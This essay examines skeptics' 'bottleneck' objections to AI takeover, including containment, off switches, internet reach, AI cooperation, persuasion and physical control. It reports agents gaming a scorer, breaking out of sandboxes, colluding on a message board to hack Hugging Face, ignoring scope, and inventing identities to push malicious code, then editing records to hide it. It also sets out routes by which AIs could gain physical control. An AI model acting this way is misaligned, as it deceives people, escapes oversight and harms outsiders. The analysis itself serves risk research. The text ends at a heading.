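# Bottleneck objections to AI takeover, and what skeptics should conclude when they fail

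## What is a bottleneck objection to AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over human society and humans cannot reverse it. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each voiced a version of it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers. Many people think a takeover is very unlikely, and they often give a bottleneck objection as their reason. They argue that an AI would need a particular thing to take over, that no AI could get it, and that a takeover therefore will not happen. For example, someone might argue that a computer has no hands, so however clever it becomes, it cannot do much to anyone. Some of these objections have failed since people first made them, which raises the question of how seriously to take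 the next one.

Official documents mostly speak of "loss of control" rather than takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". This is a little wider than takeover, since a country that won back its power grid from an AI after ten ruinous years would have lost control in the Report's sense without suffering a takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", but its scenarios need not include an uprising. People might release highly autonomous systems on purpose, or AI might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions already cover failures in today's systems, and it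 proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Takeover belongs at the strict end. Skeptics can accept this, and one skeptical forum essay, *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, equates a "hostile takeover" with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a position in which humans cannot stop the AI from doing as it wishes.

People often confuse takeover with extinction. Taking control requires breaking the other side's ability to resist, which takes far less than killing everyone. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a forum reply to researchers who had asked whether AI could kill every human, uses the Netherlands as an example. By its count, about 1,150 deaths among nine million inhabitants were enough to end Dutch resistance to an invader. So takeover may not require everything that extinction does.

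"Skeptic" also needs a narrower definition. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines skepticism as any doubt about the accounts of how advanced AI would cause catastrophe. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) separate skeptics, who grant some danger but doubt its extent, from denialists, who dismiss it. Both definitions concern AI risk in general. Someone who is very worried about AI-designed pathogens but thinks takeover very unlikely is still a skeptic about takeover.

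### The form of the argument

Written out, a bottleneck objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. *Need*: to take over, an AI would have to have X.
2. *Lack*: no AI can get X.
3. *Conclusion*: there will be no AI takeover.

One bottleneck objection is that AI lacks hands. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post whose author expects takeover, reports that newcomers to the debate tend to focus on the point that computers "don't have arms and legs so they can't hurt us". *Contra EY*, a forum essay against the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a more careful version. It claims that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of a human mind, would run on "motionless computers" and would have to rely on "imperfect human hands" for its research in the physical world.

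The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It is also easy to make, since one missing item is enough. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a general version of this point from Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society. Shermer says that doomsday scenarios are long chains of if-then steps, and that a failure at any point "would negate the apocalypse".

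But an objection needs both premises. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humankind. It would have to adopt extinction as its objective, gain control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed, and keep running once its human support was gone. Vermeer's team concluded that the AI would fail if any of the four were missing. Yet Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He therefore accepts Need but not Lack, which gives us a list of things to watch for but no reason to conclude that they will never happen.

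Few skeptics claim certainty, and the argument does not require it. If takeover really needs X, its probability cannot exceed the probability that an AI gets X. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of X must then give takeover 1% at most. If X is merely useful, that ceiling disappears, and the full sum is

P(takeover) = P(X) × P(takeover given X) + P(no X) × P(takeover given no X).

If Need is true, the last factor, the chance of takeover without X, is zero. Suppose instead that it is 10%, and that the chance of takeover with X is 50%. If the chance that the AI gets X is still 1%, the total chance of takeover is a little over 10%, and nearly all of it comes from cases where the AI never gets X. A skeptic who is right about Lack can therefore still greatly underestimate the chance of takeover.

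### Binding obstacles

An obstacle matters only if it is binding, meaning that removing it would make takeover more feasible. Consider a café with one till and two coffee machines, where the queue runs out of the door because the cashier is slow. A second till would shorten the queue, but a third machine would not, because the café never reaches the capacity of the two it has. The till is therefore the binding obstacle. Once the second till is open, the machines may become the binding obstacle instead. The owner could also bypass the original till by letting customers order by phone, which would shorten the queue even though the till is as slow as before. A bypass achieves the same end by a route that avoids the obstacle.

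"It has no hands" can therefore fail in two ways. An AI might get hands, which would make Lack false. RAND has warned policymakers that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Or an AI might turn out not to need hands, which would make Need false. Butterick, in *Domination*, calls HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the most believable AI in fiction. HAL cannot move, and works through the ship's systems and persuasion. Yampolskiy likewise answers that an AI could use hired help, digital currencies, connected devices and DNA synthesis over an internet connection.

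Whether an AI that hires a person has hands depends on what the skeptic meant by "hands". If X was a robot body, hiring a person bypasses it, and Need fails. If X was physical control, the power to move things in the world through machines or people, then Need may well be true, and the hired person counts against Lack. Either side can exploit this ambiguity. A skeptic who has lost the argument about bodies can claim to have meant physical control all along, and an opponent who has shown only that bodies are unnecessary can claim to have shown that physical control is too. Nobody can judge such an objection fairly without first defining X.

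### Three neighbouring objections

When a bottleneck objection fails, skeptics' other arguments are often unaffected. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) breaks the case for existential risk into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and such systems could take control of the future from humans. Bottleneck objections bear on the third claim, because they are about what an AI could do if it tried.

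The objection that AI will not want power is about whether it would try to take over. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that evolution gave humans their drives for resources and influence, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. If he is right, even an AI with a million robot bodies would be no threat. Showing that he is wrong would still leave open whether an AI could get the physical means to take over.

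Other skeptics hold that AI will never be capable enough. Some think superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level, is impossible, though Yampolskiy observes that they typically agree it could do harm if it existed. Someone who argues from the missing hands makes no claim about how intelligent machines will become. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because X can itself be an ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several abilities that a system might need for loss of control, including deception, evading oversight, and making and maintaining copies of itself. "No AI will ever keep copies of itself running against our will" is a bottleneck objection because it denies AI one of these specific abilities, whereas "Machines will never really think" is a doubt about AI's general capability, like the doubts about superintelligence.

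A bottleneck objection is easily confused with the claim that takeover will merely take longer. *Contra EY* argues that because computers can't move and rely on human hands, a novel piece of engineering would take thirty years or more. That delay could be very valuable if people used it well, but it is no reason to think takeover will never come unless something in those thirty years prevents it. On a related point, Grace says more explicitly that AI systems may gain influence slowly because they may lack legal rights, wages and positions of power, but might still take power in the long run if nothing else changes. It is useful to ask anyone who objects that AI needs human hands what they expect to happen after the thirty years.

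### Refuted premises and standing conclusions

Refuting a premise removes one reason to accept a conclusion, and whether we should still accept it depends on what other reasons there are. Suppose a friend tells you that a restaurant will be closed tonight because the owner is abroad, and an hour later you meet the owner in the street. Your friend's premise is false, but the restaurant may still be closed because it is Monday.

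So far, every failed bottleneck objection is in the same position as the friend's remark. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described loss of control as a set of hypothesised scenarios, and no takeover has happened since. Critics have refuted at most some instances of Need or Lack, not the conclusion that there will be no takeover.

Skeptics should not take much comfort from the absence of a takeover so far. Most people who fear takeover expect it from systems more capable than any yet built, so both sides would have predicted roughly this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell keeps a list of remarks that AI researchers are likely to regret. Yampolskiy reproduces one in which a researcher reasons that since no machine has killed millions, "by induction, it cannot happen in the future". An experiment can quickly refute Lack, but only a takeover can refute the conclusion,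 and afterward there may be no one left to correct the record. So for a long while we would see premises refuted while the conclusion stood, whether the skeptics were right or wrong.

### The proposal

The bad fortunes of these objections suggest a rule for dealing with the next one. Step by step, the reasoning is this:

1. Bottleneck objections form an argument class, a group of arguments that share a form and that one can judge together by their record.
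2. The class has a bad record: again and again, a premise has turned out false.
3. The record of past members predicts how new members will fare.
4. So a new bottleneck objection deserves less weight than it would get on its own merits.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make a similar argument. They sort skeptical arguments by the type of mistake they find in each, and they answer those who call some advance impossible by pointing out that many things AI does today would have seemed impossible a generation ago. Their class is broader because it includes anything that anyone has declared impossible, but they too treat past failures as a reason to distrust new confident claims.

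A skeptic can resist this argument at several points. The form that the objections share is not itself a defect, because good arguments have it too. For example, nobody will walk from Scotland to Iceland, because that would require land between them and there is none. The failed objections must therefore have gone wrong in what people put for X. The record also has to include the obstacles that held, which tend to attract less comment than those that fell. Whether past failures are evidence about a new X depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of the next. Step 4 concerns only the weight of an argument, so someone could accept all four steps and still think takeover very unlikely, for instance on LeCun's grounds.

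"Less weight" can mean at least three policies, each of which differs from ordinary practice in its own way. Ordinary practice is to assess each argument separately. For example, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrite three arguments common in the media as explicit premises and conclusions, then ask whether each argument is valid and whether its premises are true. They do not consider how similar arguments have fared elsewhere.

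To *discard* a class of objections is to ignore new members of it. Yampolskiy does something similar with objections such as Einstein's Cat and Gilligan's Island, which he calls too weak to be worth describing, but he judges them by their quality rather than by the record of their class. To *discount* is to consider a new objection but give it less weight. To *raise the burden* is to require extra evidence before giving it any weight. For the objection about hands, the skeptic would have to show both that an AI could not get physical control and that no bypass exists. This is a lighter demand than Yampolskiy's. He places the burden of proof on developers, who must show that their systems are safe regardless of the record of anyone's arguments.

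Suppose you put the chance of AI takeover at 10%, and a new objection, taken at face value, would lower your estimate to 2%. If you discard the objection, you stay at 10%. If you discount it, you might move to 6%. If you raise the burden of proof, you stay at 10% until the skeptic produces the extra evidence, then move to 2%. Now suppose you hear five such objections in a row, all plausible but none backed by extra evidence. Discounting cuts your estimate by two-fifths each time, so you end below 1%, even though all five arguments may be bad. Under either of the other policies, you stay at 10%. Then a sixth skeptic presents an obstacle that really does bind, with the evidence to prove it. You move to 2% if you raised the burden, but you stay at 10% if you discard objections, because you never look at the evidence.

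## Which objections about containment and reach have failed?

Step 2 of that argument, the bad record, is a claim about history, so we can check it one objection at a time. We start with the objections about what an AI can do from inside a computer, because AI companies now test them, intentionally or not. Skeptics have held that people can keep an AI in a sealed environment, that they can always switch it off, that it cannot act on the outside world through the internet, that separate AIs will not cooperate, and that an AI cannot deceive or recruit people. We call an objection *refuted as stated* if its exact claim has turned out to be false, *weakened* if the evidence counts against it without settling the question, *standing* if it has survived a real test, and *untested* if it has not faced one.

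### The AI-box games

The oldest well-known test of these objections was a game. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky recalls that people kept asking him why we couldn't build an AI and keep it "isolated in the computer, so that it can't do any harm". He would reply that an AI far more intelligent than a human would talk someone into releasing it, and they would answer that no words could make them do that. Eventually he offered to play the AI himself in a private chat lasting at least two hours, and to pay the "gatekeeper" $10 if he failed to persuade them to let him out. According to Yudkowsky's page on the games, Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, and David McFadzean did the same in July in a game played for $20.

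McFadzean knew before the second game that Russell had given in, but he still said he couldn't imagine "anything even a transhuman AI could say" that would get him to open the box. A human then persuaded him to open it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that when you can't think of an argument that would persuade you, you have learned only that your own search hasn't found one. That is a fair point against any objection that rests on what its author can imagine.

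The games show little else, because no AI took part and the gatekeepers knew they were releasing a man who was pretending to be one. Yudkowsky (2002) explained on a mailing list that he kept the conversations secret so that readers could not tell themselves they would have resisted. But this also means that nobody outside the games can check whether the gatekeepers gave in for a reason that would persuade a real guard. They may have thought that a little publicity for the dangers of AI was worth ten dollars.

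The rules favoured the AI as well. The first two games had none beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum, but the protocol that Yudkowsky wrote afterwards gives one gatekeeper sole power over the decision and forbids them to stop talking early. A real laboratory could require a committee's approval or end the conversation. Yudkowsky won the first two games, then played three more against people who offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he got out. He won the first of these, lost the next two and gave up, for a total of three wins in five. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

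### Two incidents in July 2026

Much better evidence came 24 years later, in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The test requires an AI agent (a copy of a model that works through a long task by itself) to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with each other. Some of them gained internet access and made contact with each other, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

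OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike and published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also gave six days of access to three unpaid outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed with the number of attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were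 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

The agents wanted a passing score, but many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted route. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so hundreds looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. This effort was wasted because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answers.

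The attack lost most of its force by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research network until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to start shutting down the test runs. OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

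The investigators admit a weakness in these findings. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed errors in its analysis but no lies, and they are not confident that they would have caught a lie.

The second incident took place between 25 and 28 July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their assignment in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. AISI counted 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several human identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve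 the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Most of the 19 actions in AISI's count came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are closer to one bad episode than to 19 independent ones. AISI had also deliberately given the agents open internet access and had the developers' misuse filters switched off. It cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test.

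### Sealed environments

OpenAI had "tested and validated" its sandbox before the agents got out of it. Meta also disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test, according to DHInsights. Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes an earlier case in which Anthropic's Mythos hacked its way onto the open internet and then posted details of how it had done so. By September, AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing those environments was a "losing battle", since the agents would be much more capable in six months.

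But the people who argued with Yudkowsky meant sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. OpenAI's sandbox was less strict, because its agents could reach an internal service that supplied them with software, and that service could reach the internet. Nobody has shown that an AI can get out of a machine with no connections.

This defence saves the objection, but a skeptic who relies on containment then has to claim that developers *will* keep dangerous AIs sealed, which is much harder to believe than that they *could*. OpenAI connected its sandboxes because agents need software to do their work, and AISI opened its own to the internet because it wanted to see the most the models could do. A sealed AI is safer but much less useful, and the people who run AI systems keep choosing the useful kind. They also release many of their models to the public, and a model that millions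 of people already use doesn't have to escape.

One small piece of evidence supports the skeptic. AISI's agents explored their sandbox but did not try to break out into the institute's internal systems. However, they already had internet access, so they had less to gain from breaking out than OpenAI's agents did.

### The off switch

In June 2016, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, answered a question about hostile superintelligence at a conference in Stockholm. Gizmodo quotes him asking whether humans wouldn't "notice this, and start turning off the computers". He described the alternative, a mad race in which the AI moved from computer to computer while people tried to switch them off, as "a movie", according to a longer quotation in Gizmodo Australia.

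Schmidt's reply assumes that people will notice the danger, and that the switch will work once they do.

The evidence weakens the objection that people would notice misbehaving AIs in time to stop them. OpenAI's agents first left each other messages on 12 May and first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the people who handled security incidents in July did not understand what was happening. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed the holes it had found, wiped the agents' message board without realising its importance, and allowed testing to resume. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs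 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

This also counts against a more careful version of the objection. In a 2019 conversation that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected AI systems to fail in minor ways before they failed in catastrophic ones. People would then presumably "learn from that and not just hack around it". OpenAI hacked around such a failure on 5 July. The company responded more seriously to the much larger failure that followed. It paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. So Shah may be right that people learn from failures, but in this case it took a large one.

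A skeptic could reply that OpenAI was careless, because it has automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is a good reason to expect better next time. However, Schmidt's claim was about what people would do, and in this case they didn't do it. AISI was quicker, ending every run within an hour of its alert, but by then its agents had been misbehaving for about three days.

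The agents have stopped every time people ended their runs. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that, on finding their access to Hugging Face revoked, either waited for it to come back or posted a notice to tell the others. The researchers also found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from humans.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the agents had any reason to resist, and there is little sign that they thought about it. Alexander asks what such an AI would do if it understood that a shutdown would lower its score. He also cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that is truly rogue, meaning that it has left its developer's servers and is acting to evade human control. OpenAI's agents only misbehaved. They ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so one company could shut them all down. The switch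 would be much less useful against copies running on machines whose owners didn't know about them or didn't want to help.

Schmidt no longer assumes that people could switch an AI off. In December 2024 he said that humans would need to make sure the AI could not counteract attempts to shut it down (Fortune, 2024). Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have since proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn off their AIs quickly.

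### Reach through the internet

It is hard to find a skeptic who says plainly that an AI could do nothing over the internet. In April 2023, *Stuxnet, not Skynet* attributed the closest view to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Michael Shermer and the economics writer Noah Smith. The view is that AI systems are merely computer programs, and everyday experience shows that computer programs aren't dangerous, or at least not dangerous enough to end the world. This summary comes from an opponent and may be unfair. One commenter on the post objected that Aaronson had only asked how the next model or two, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, would kill everyone.

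The view has failed as a claim about reach. OpenAI's agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They did this partly by exploiting previously unknown security flaws. AISI's agents sent messages and files to strangers and proposed changes to other people's software. All these actions affected computers or people that had nothing to do with the tests.

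None of these incidents did much damage, though. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, and AISI found no real-world harm. A skeptic can reasonably say that breaking into a company is very far from controlling a society, and that an AI would still need robots, weapons or hired labour to take control. The incidents don't affect that argument, but they do refute the idea that an AI is harmless because it is only software.

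### Cooperation between AIs

A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argued that the takeover story works only if a single AI is in charge, because otherwise "my good AI will stop your bad AI". The commenter wrote that assuming AIs would all cooperate against humanity requires some "galaxy-brained take" about how they could make deals by revealing their source code to one another.

At OpenAI, cooperation began more simply, when one agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. They had separate tasks and nobody had told them to work together, but OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in other settings and thinks the habit may have carried over. The agents divided up the work, gave one another assignments, and handed over their notes when their time ran out. Some ran experiments that were likely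 to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. At the height of the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board took part. AISI saw something similar on a small scale when one of its agents left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

These agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Nearly all the agents at OpenAI were copies of one model, the rest came from the same company, and they were all trying to fool the same scorer. Even so, they overwrote each other's work and ignored each other's requests to pause, and one accidentally impersonated another. The events at OpenAI provide little evidence about whether AIs built by rival companies, with conflicting goals, would cooperate against the people who run them.

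The transcripts are more informative about the objection that good AI will stop bad AI. A few agents refused to take part in the hacking, and one called it "clearly unethical". But Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

AIs did better as guards when people gave them that job. Alexander points out that Hugging Face used another developer's AI to work out what had happened to it, and OpenAI's monitors easily caught the behaviour when the company ran them on the old records. So a skeptic can still hope that good AIs will stop bad ones if someone assigns them to watch, but it would be unwise to expect them to do so unasked.

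### Deceiving and recruiting people

In 2002, McFadzean claimed that nothing the AI said would persuade him. An AI that could not deceive or persuade anyone would have a hard time getting people to do things for it, so this inability, if real, is a serious obstacle to takeover.

OpenAI's agents hardly tested this objection. One suggested to the others that they email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but dropped the plan after another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access). Without being told to deceive anyone, AISI's agent invented people and used them to pressure a real person. AISI says this kind of deception in pursuit of a goal had been largely theoretical until recently.

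Still, the maintainer said no. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports the same outcome, and AISI adds that a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a purpose-built secure environment. Human judgment worked here as the skeptic said it would, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

McFadzean's claim, "I would refuse", is also about only one person, but an AI that needs help can ask many people and may need only one of them to agree. If each person has a 1% chance of giving in and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 people gives in is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real people warn one another, so their decisions aren't independent and the true figure could be much lower. But to argue that the need to persuade people would stop an AI, a skeptic has to show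 that nearly everyone with something useful to give would refuse, not just most people.

Neither incident involved a person who knowingly worked for an AI. AISI's agent aimed to get people to approve or run its code without understanding what the code was, which is more deception than recruitment.

### Test scores and power

Several experts thought people were making too much of the Hugging Face incident. Newport, a computer scientist, wrote on 27 July that there had been no "rogue" agent, and that getting around internet restrictions and hacking into servers were exactly what such systems were designed to do. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the AI "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that the fault lay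 with the people who had set up a test that rewarded success and then relaxed the security controls. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes Buckley's remarks as an attempt to play down the incident. The Live Science article also warned readers to separate the technical evidence from the marketing, since AI companies like their models to look powerful.

Those judgments date from July, a month before the detailed findings, which contradict part of them. OpenAI did not ask its agents to do what they did, because their instructions allowed them to attack only one target through one flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, and then carried on. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

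The skeptics were right about the motive. The agents were after test scores, and there is no sign that any of them wanted control for its own sake. Their setup also mattered. When OpenAI later gave its models the same kind of test with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anyone who doubts takeover because AIs will not want power can therefore accept everything in these reports and keep that doubt, but can no longer claim that a developer's test environment will hold an AI that tries to get out.

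Alexander replies that an AI "only doing what it was told" is what people who fear takeover have been describing all along. In their most famous thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the whole world into paperclips. The AI takes control because control helps it make paperclips, not because it loves power.

There are faint signs of this at OpenAI. The investigators had an AI classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, but 66 also had a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials. Nobody checked these classifications in detail, so the numbers are rough. OpenAI also noticed some agents setting their own tasks aside to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Stolen credentials are a small kind of power,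 and these agents wanted them only for the sake of a test. The skeptic's case now depends on AIs with larger goals not seeking larger kinds of power in the same way.

| Objection | Who made it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can keep an AI sealed in | Yudkowsky's opponents, 2002 | Agents got out of test environments at several companies | Refuted as stated for the sandboxes in use; untested for a machine with no connections |
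| People would notice the danger | Schmidt, 2016 | OpenAI missed or misread signs from May to July 2026 | Weakened |
| People could then switch the AI off | Schmidt, 2016 | The agents stopped when people ended the runs | Standing, but only against agents that did not resist |
| Software cannot reach the outside world | Aaronson, Shermer and Smith, 2023, in an opponent's summary | Agents broke into outside servers and contacted strangers | Refuted as stated |
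| Separate AIs will not cooperate | A forum commenter on a 2023 post | About 1,200 agents shared a message board, and about 700 joined an attack | Refuted as stated for copies of one model; untested for rival developers' AIs |
| Good AIs will stop bad ones | The same commenter | No agent alerted a human, though AI monitors worked when people used them | Weakened |
| An AI cannot deceive or recruit people | McFadzean, 2002, speaking for himself | An agent invented human identities, and its target refused | Weakened on deception; untested on recruitment |

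## Is the lack of physical control a real obstacle?

The agents that misbehaved in July 2026 broke into servers and wrote to strangers, but as far as anyone has reported, they never moved a physical object. Their actions therefore do little to answer the best-known bottleneck objection, which is that an AI cannot take over a world full of soldiers and power stations because software has no arms or legs.

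Randall Munroe, a cartoonist who once worked on robots at NASA, made an early, lighthearted version of this objection in *Robot Apocalypse*. Asked by a reader how long humanity would last in a robot uprising, he replied that the uprising would soon be over because the robots "would all break down or get stuck against walls". He imagined every existing machine turning on its owner. Laboratory robots would charge at closed doors and fall over, and most of those that reached the corridor would end up attacking a paper towel dispenser in a nearby bathroom. But Munroe explicitly assumed no technological advances, so his answer applies only to the machines that existed at the time.

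*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* makes a complaint that is less likely to become outdated. It calls much of the discussion of takeover "highly superficial" for skipping the practical difficulties. This complaint leaves open whether an AI could ever gain physical control, but to answer it, people who expect takeover would have to explain how an AI could do so.

The answer depends on what an AI would need physical control for. People often conflate three claims: that AI can cause physical harm, that it can defeat armed forces, and that it can keep its own hardware running, including supplying electricity and spare parts, without human help. Evidence for one claim may provide very little support for the others. A fatal lift accident, for example, shows that a machine can cause physical harm, but not that it can defeat an army.

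### Karnofsky's population of AIs

Holden Karnofsky responds to this objection in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that AIs no smarter than people would be enough to defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. Earlier accounts mostly relied on a superintelligence that invents overwhelming weapons.

Karnofsky's arithmetic adapts estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra. If training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same amount of computing could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies at once for a year, which is more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. Each copy could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Karnofsky asks us to imagine a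 similar number of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He says we would worry about them, so we should also worry about AIs without bodies.

The comparison leaves out physical control, which is the point in dispute. People on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, whereas the AIs would be in buildings on Earth, using power that we could cut off. Karnofsky grants that the threat of being unplugged would make things harder for them. He thinks they would get around it by acquiring what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and build equipment without fear of shutdown.

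People who expect AI takeover usually argue that software could gain physical control in several ways. AIs could pay or persuade people to act for them, or commandeer existing machines. People might also hand over control voluntarily, and someone could build robots.

### Paying and persuading people

Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them or making them honest promises. The allies could then rent servers and buy property for a headquarters in their own names, which might make it hard for the authorities to see that anything was wrong.

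People have run errands for AIs. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop for about a month. Claude could ask people from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, to restock the shelves.

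These were harmless jobs in an experiment, and the people who stocked the shop knew they were working for an AI. The jobs show that an AI without hands can get small things done by asking. They don't show whether people would help an AI against other people. In the one case where an agent pressed a software maintainer hard, in July 2026, the maintainer refused.

A near miss in the US military is more instructive, because the people involved were armed. Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI Is That It Is Run By Evil Warmongers*, cites a CNN story about an AI-assisted intelligence report that described a Chinese ship carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The AI had made this up. According to CNN, US planes were already in the air, preparing to attack the ship, before human intelligence caught the error, and the episode "almost started a war".

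No AI was trying to deceive anyone here, and none needed a body, because human pilots would have carried out the attack. This counts against the view that a machine's words are harmless until it can act physically. But people checked the story and called off the attack. That is only limited reassurance, because an AI that wanted the planes to attack might have tried to defeat the check as well. We also can't infer much from this near miss about hired labour, which would have to go on for months or years without anyone asking who was paying.

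### Commandeering machines

Karnofsky also expects that AIs could operate existing robots and military equipment remotely. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around five million, with the largest share in China. But most of them do a single repetitive job, such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards, so an AI that seized one would gain only the ability to do that job.

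Other machines are more mobile. Self-driving taxis already work in big cities, and four-legged robots have begun to patrol oil refineries. A hostile AI that controlled such machines could presumably injure people, but it would still be a long way from governing them. It would also have to gain access to each kind of machine and learn to operate it.

The July incidents make a break-in at a robot operator easier to believe, though nobody has reported that those agents reached a machine with moving parts. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) cite experiments in which language models learned to use software tools as evidence that an AI can have effects without a robotic body. They add that these experiments do not establish that AI can reliably operate critical infrastructure. They argue that what an AI can do physically depends on which actions its connections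 allow and what limits people have put on them. That seems right, so neither the fact that a model is only software nor the fact that robots exist is enough to settle the matter.

### People handing over control

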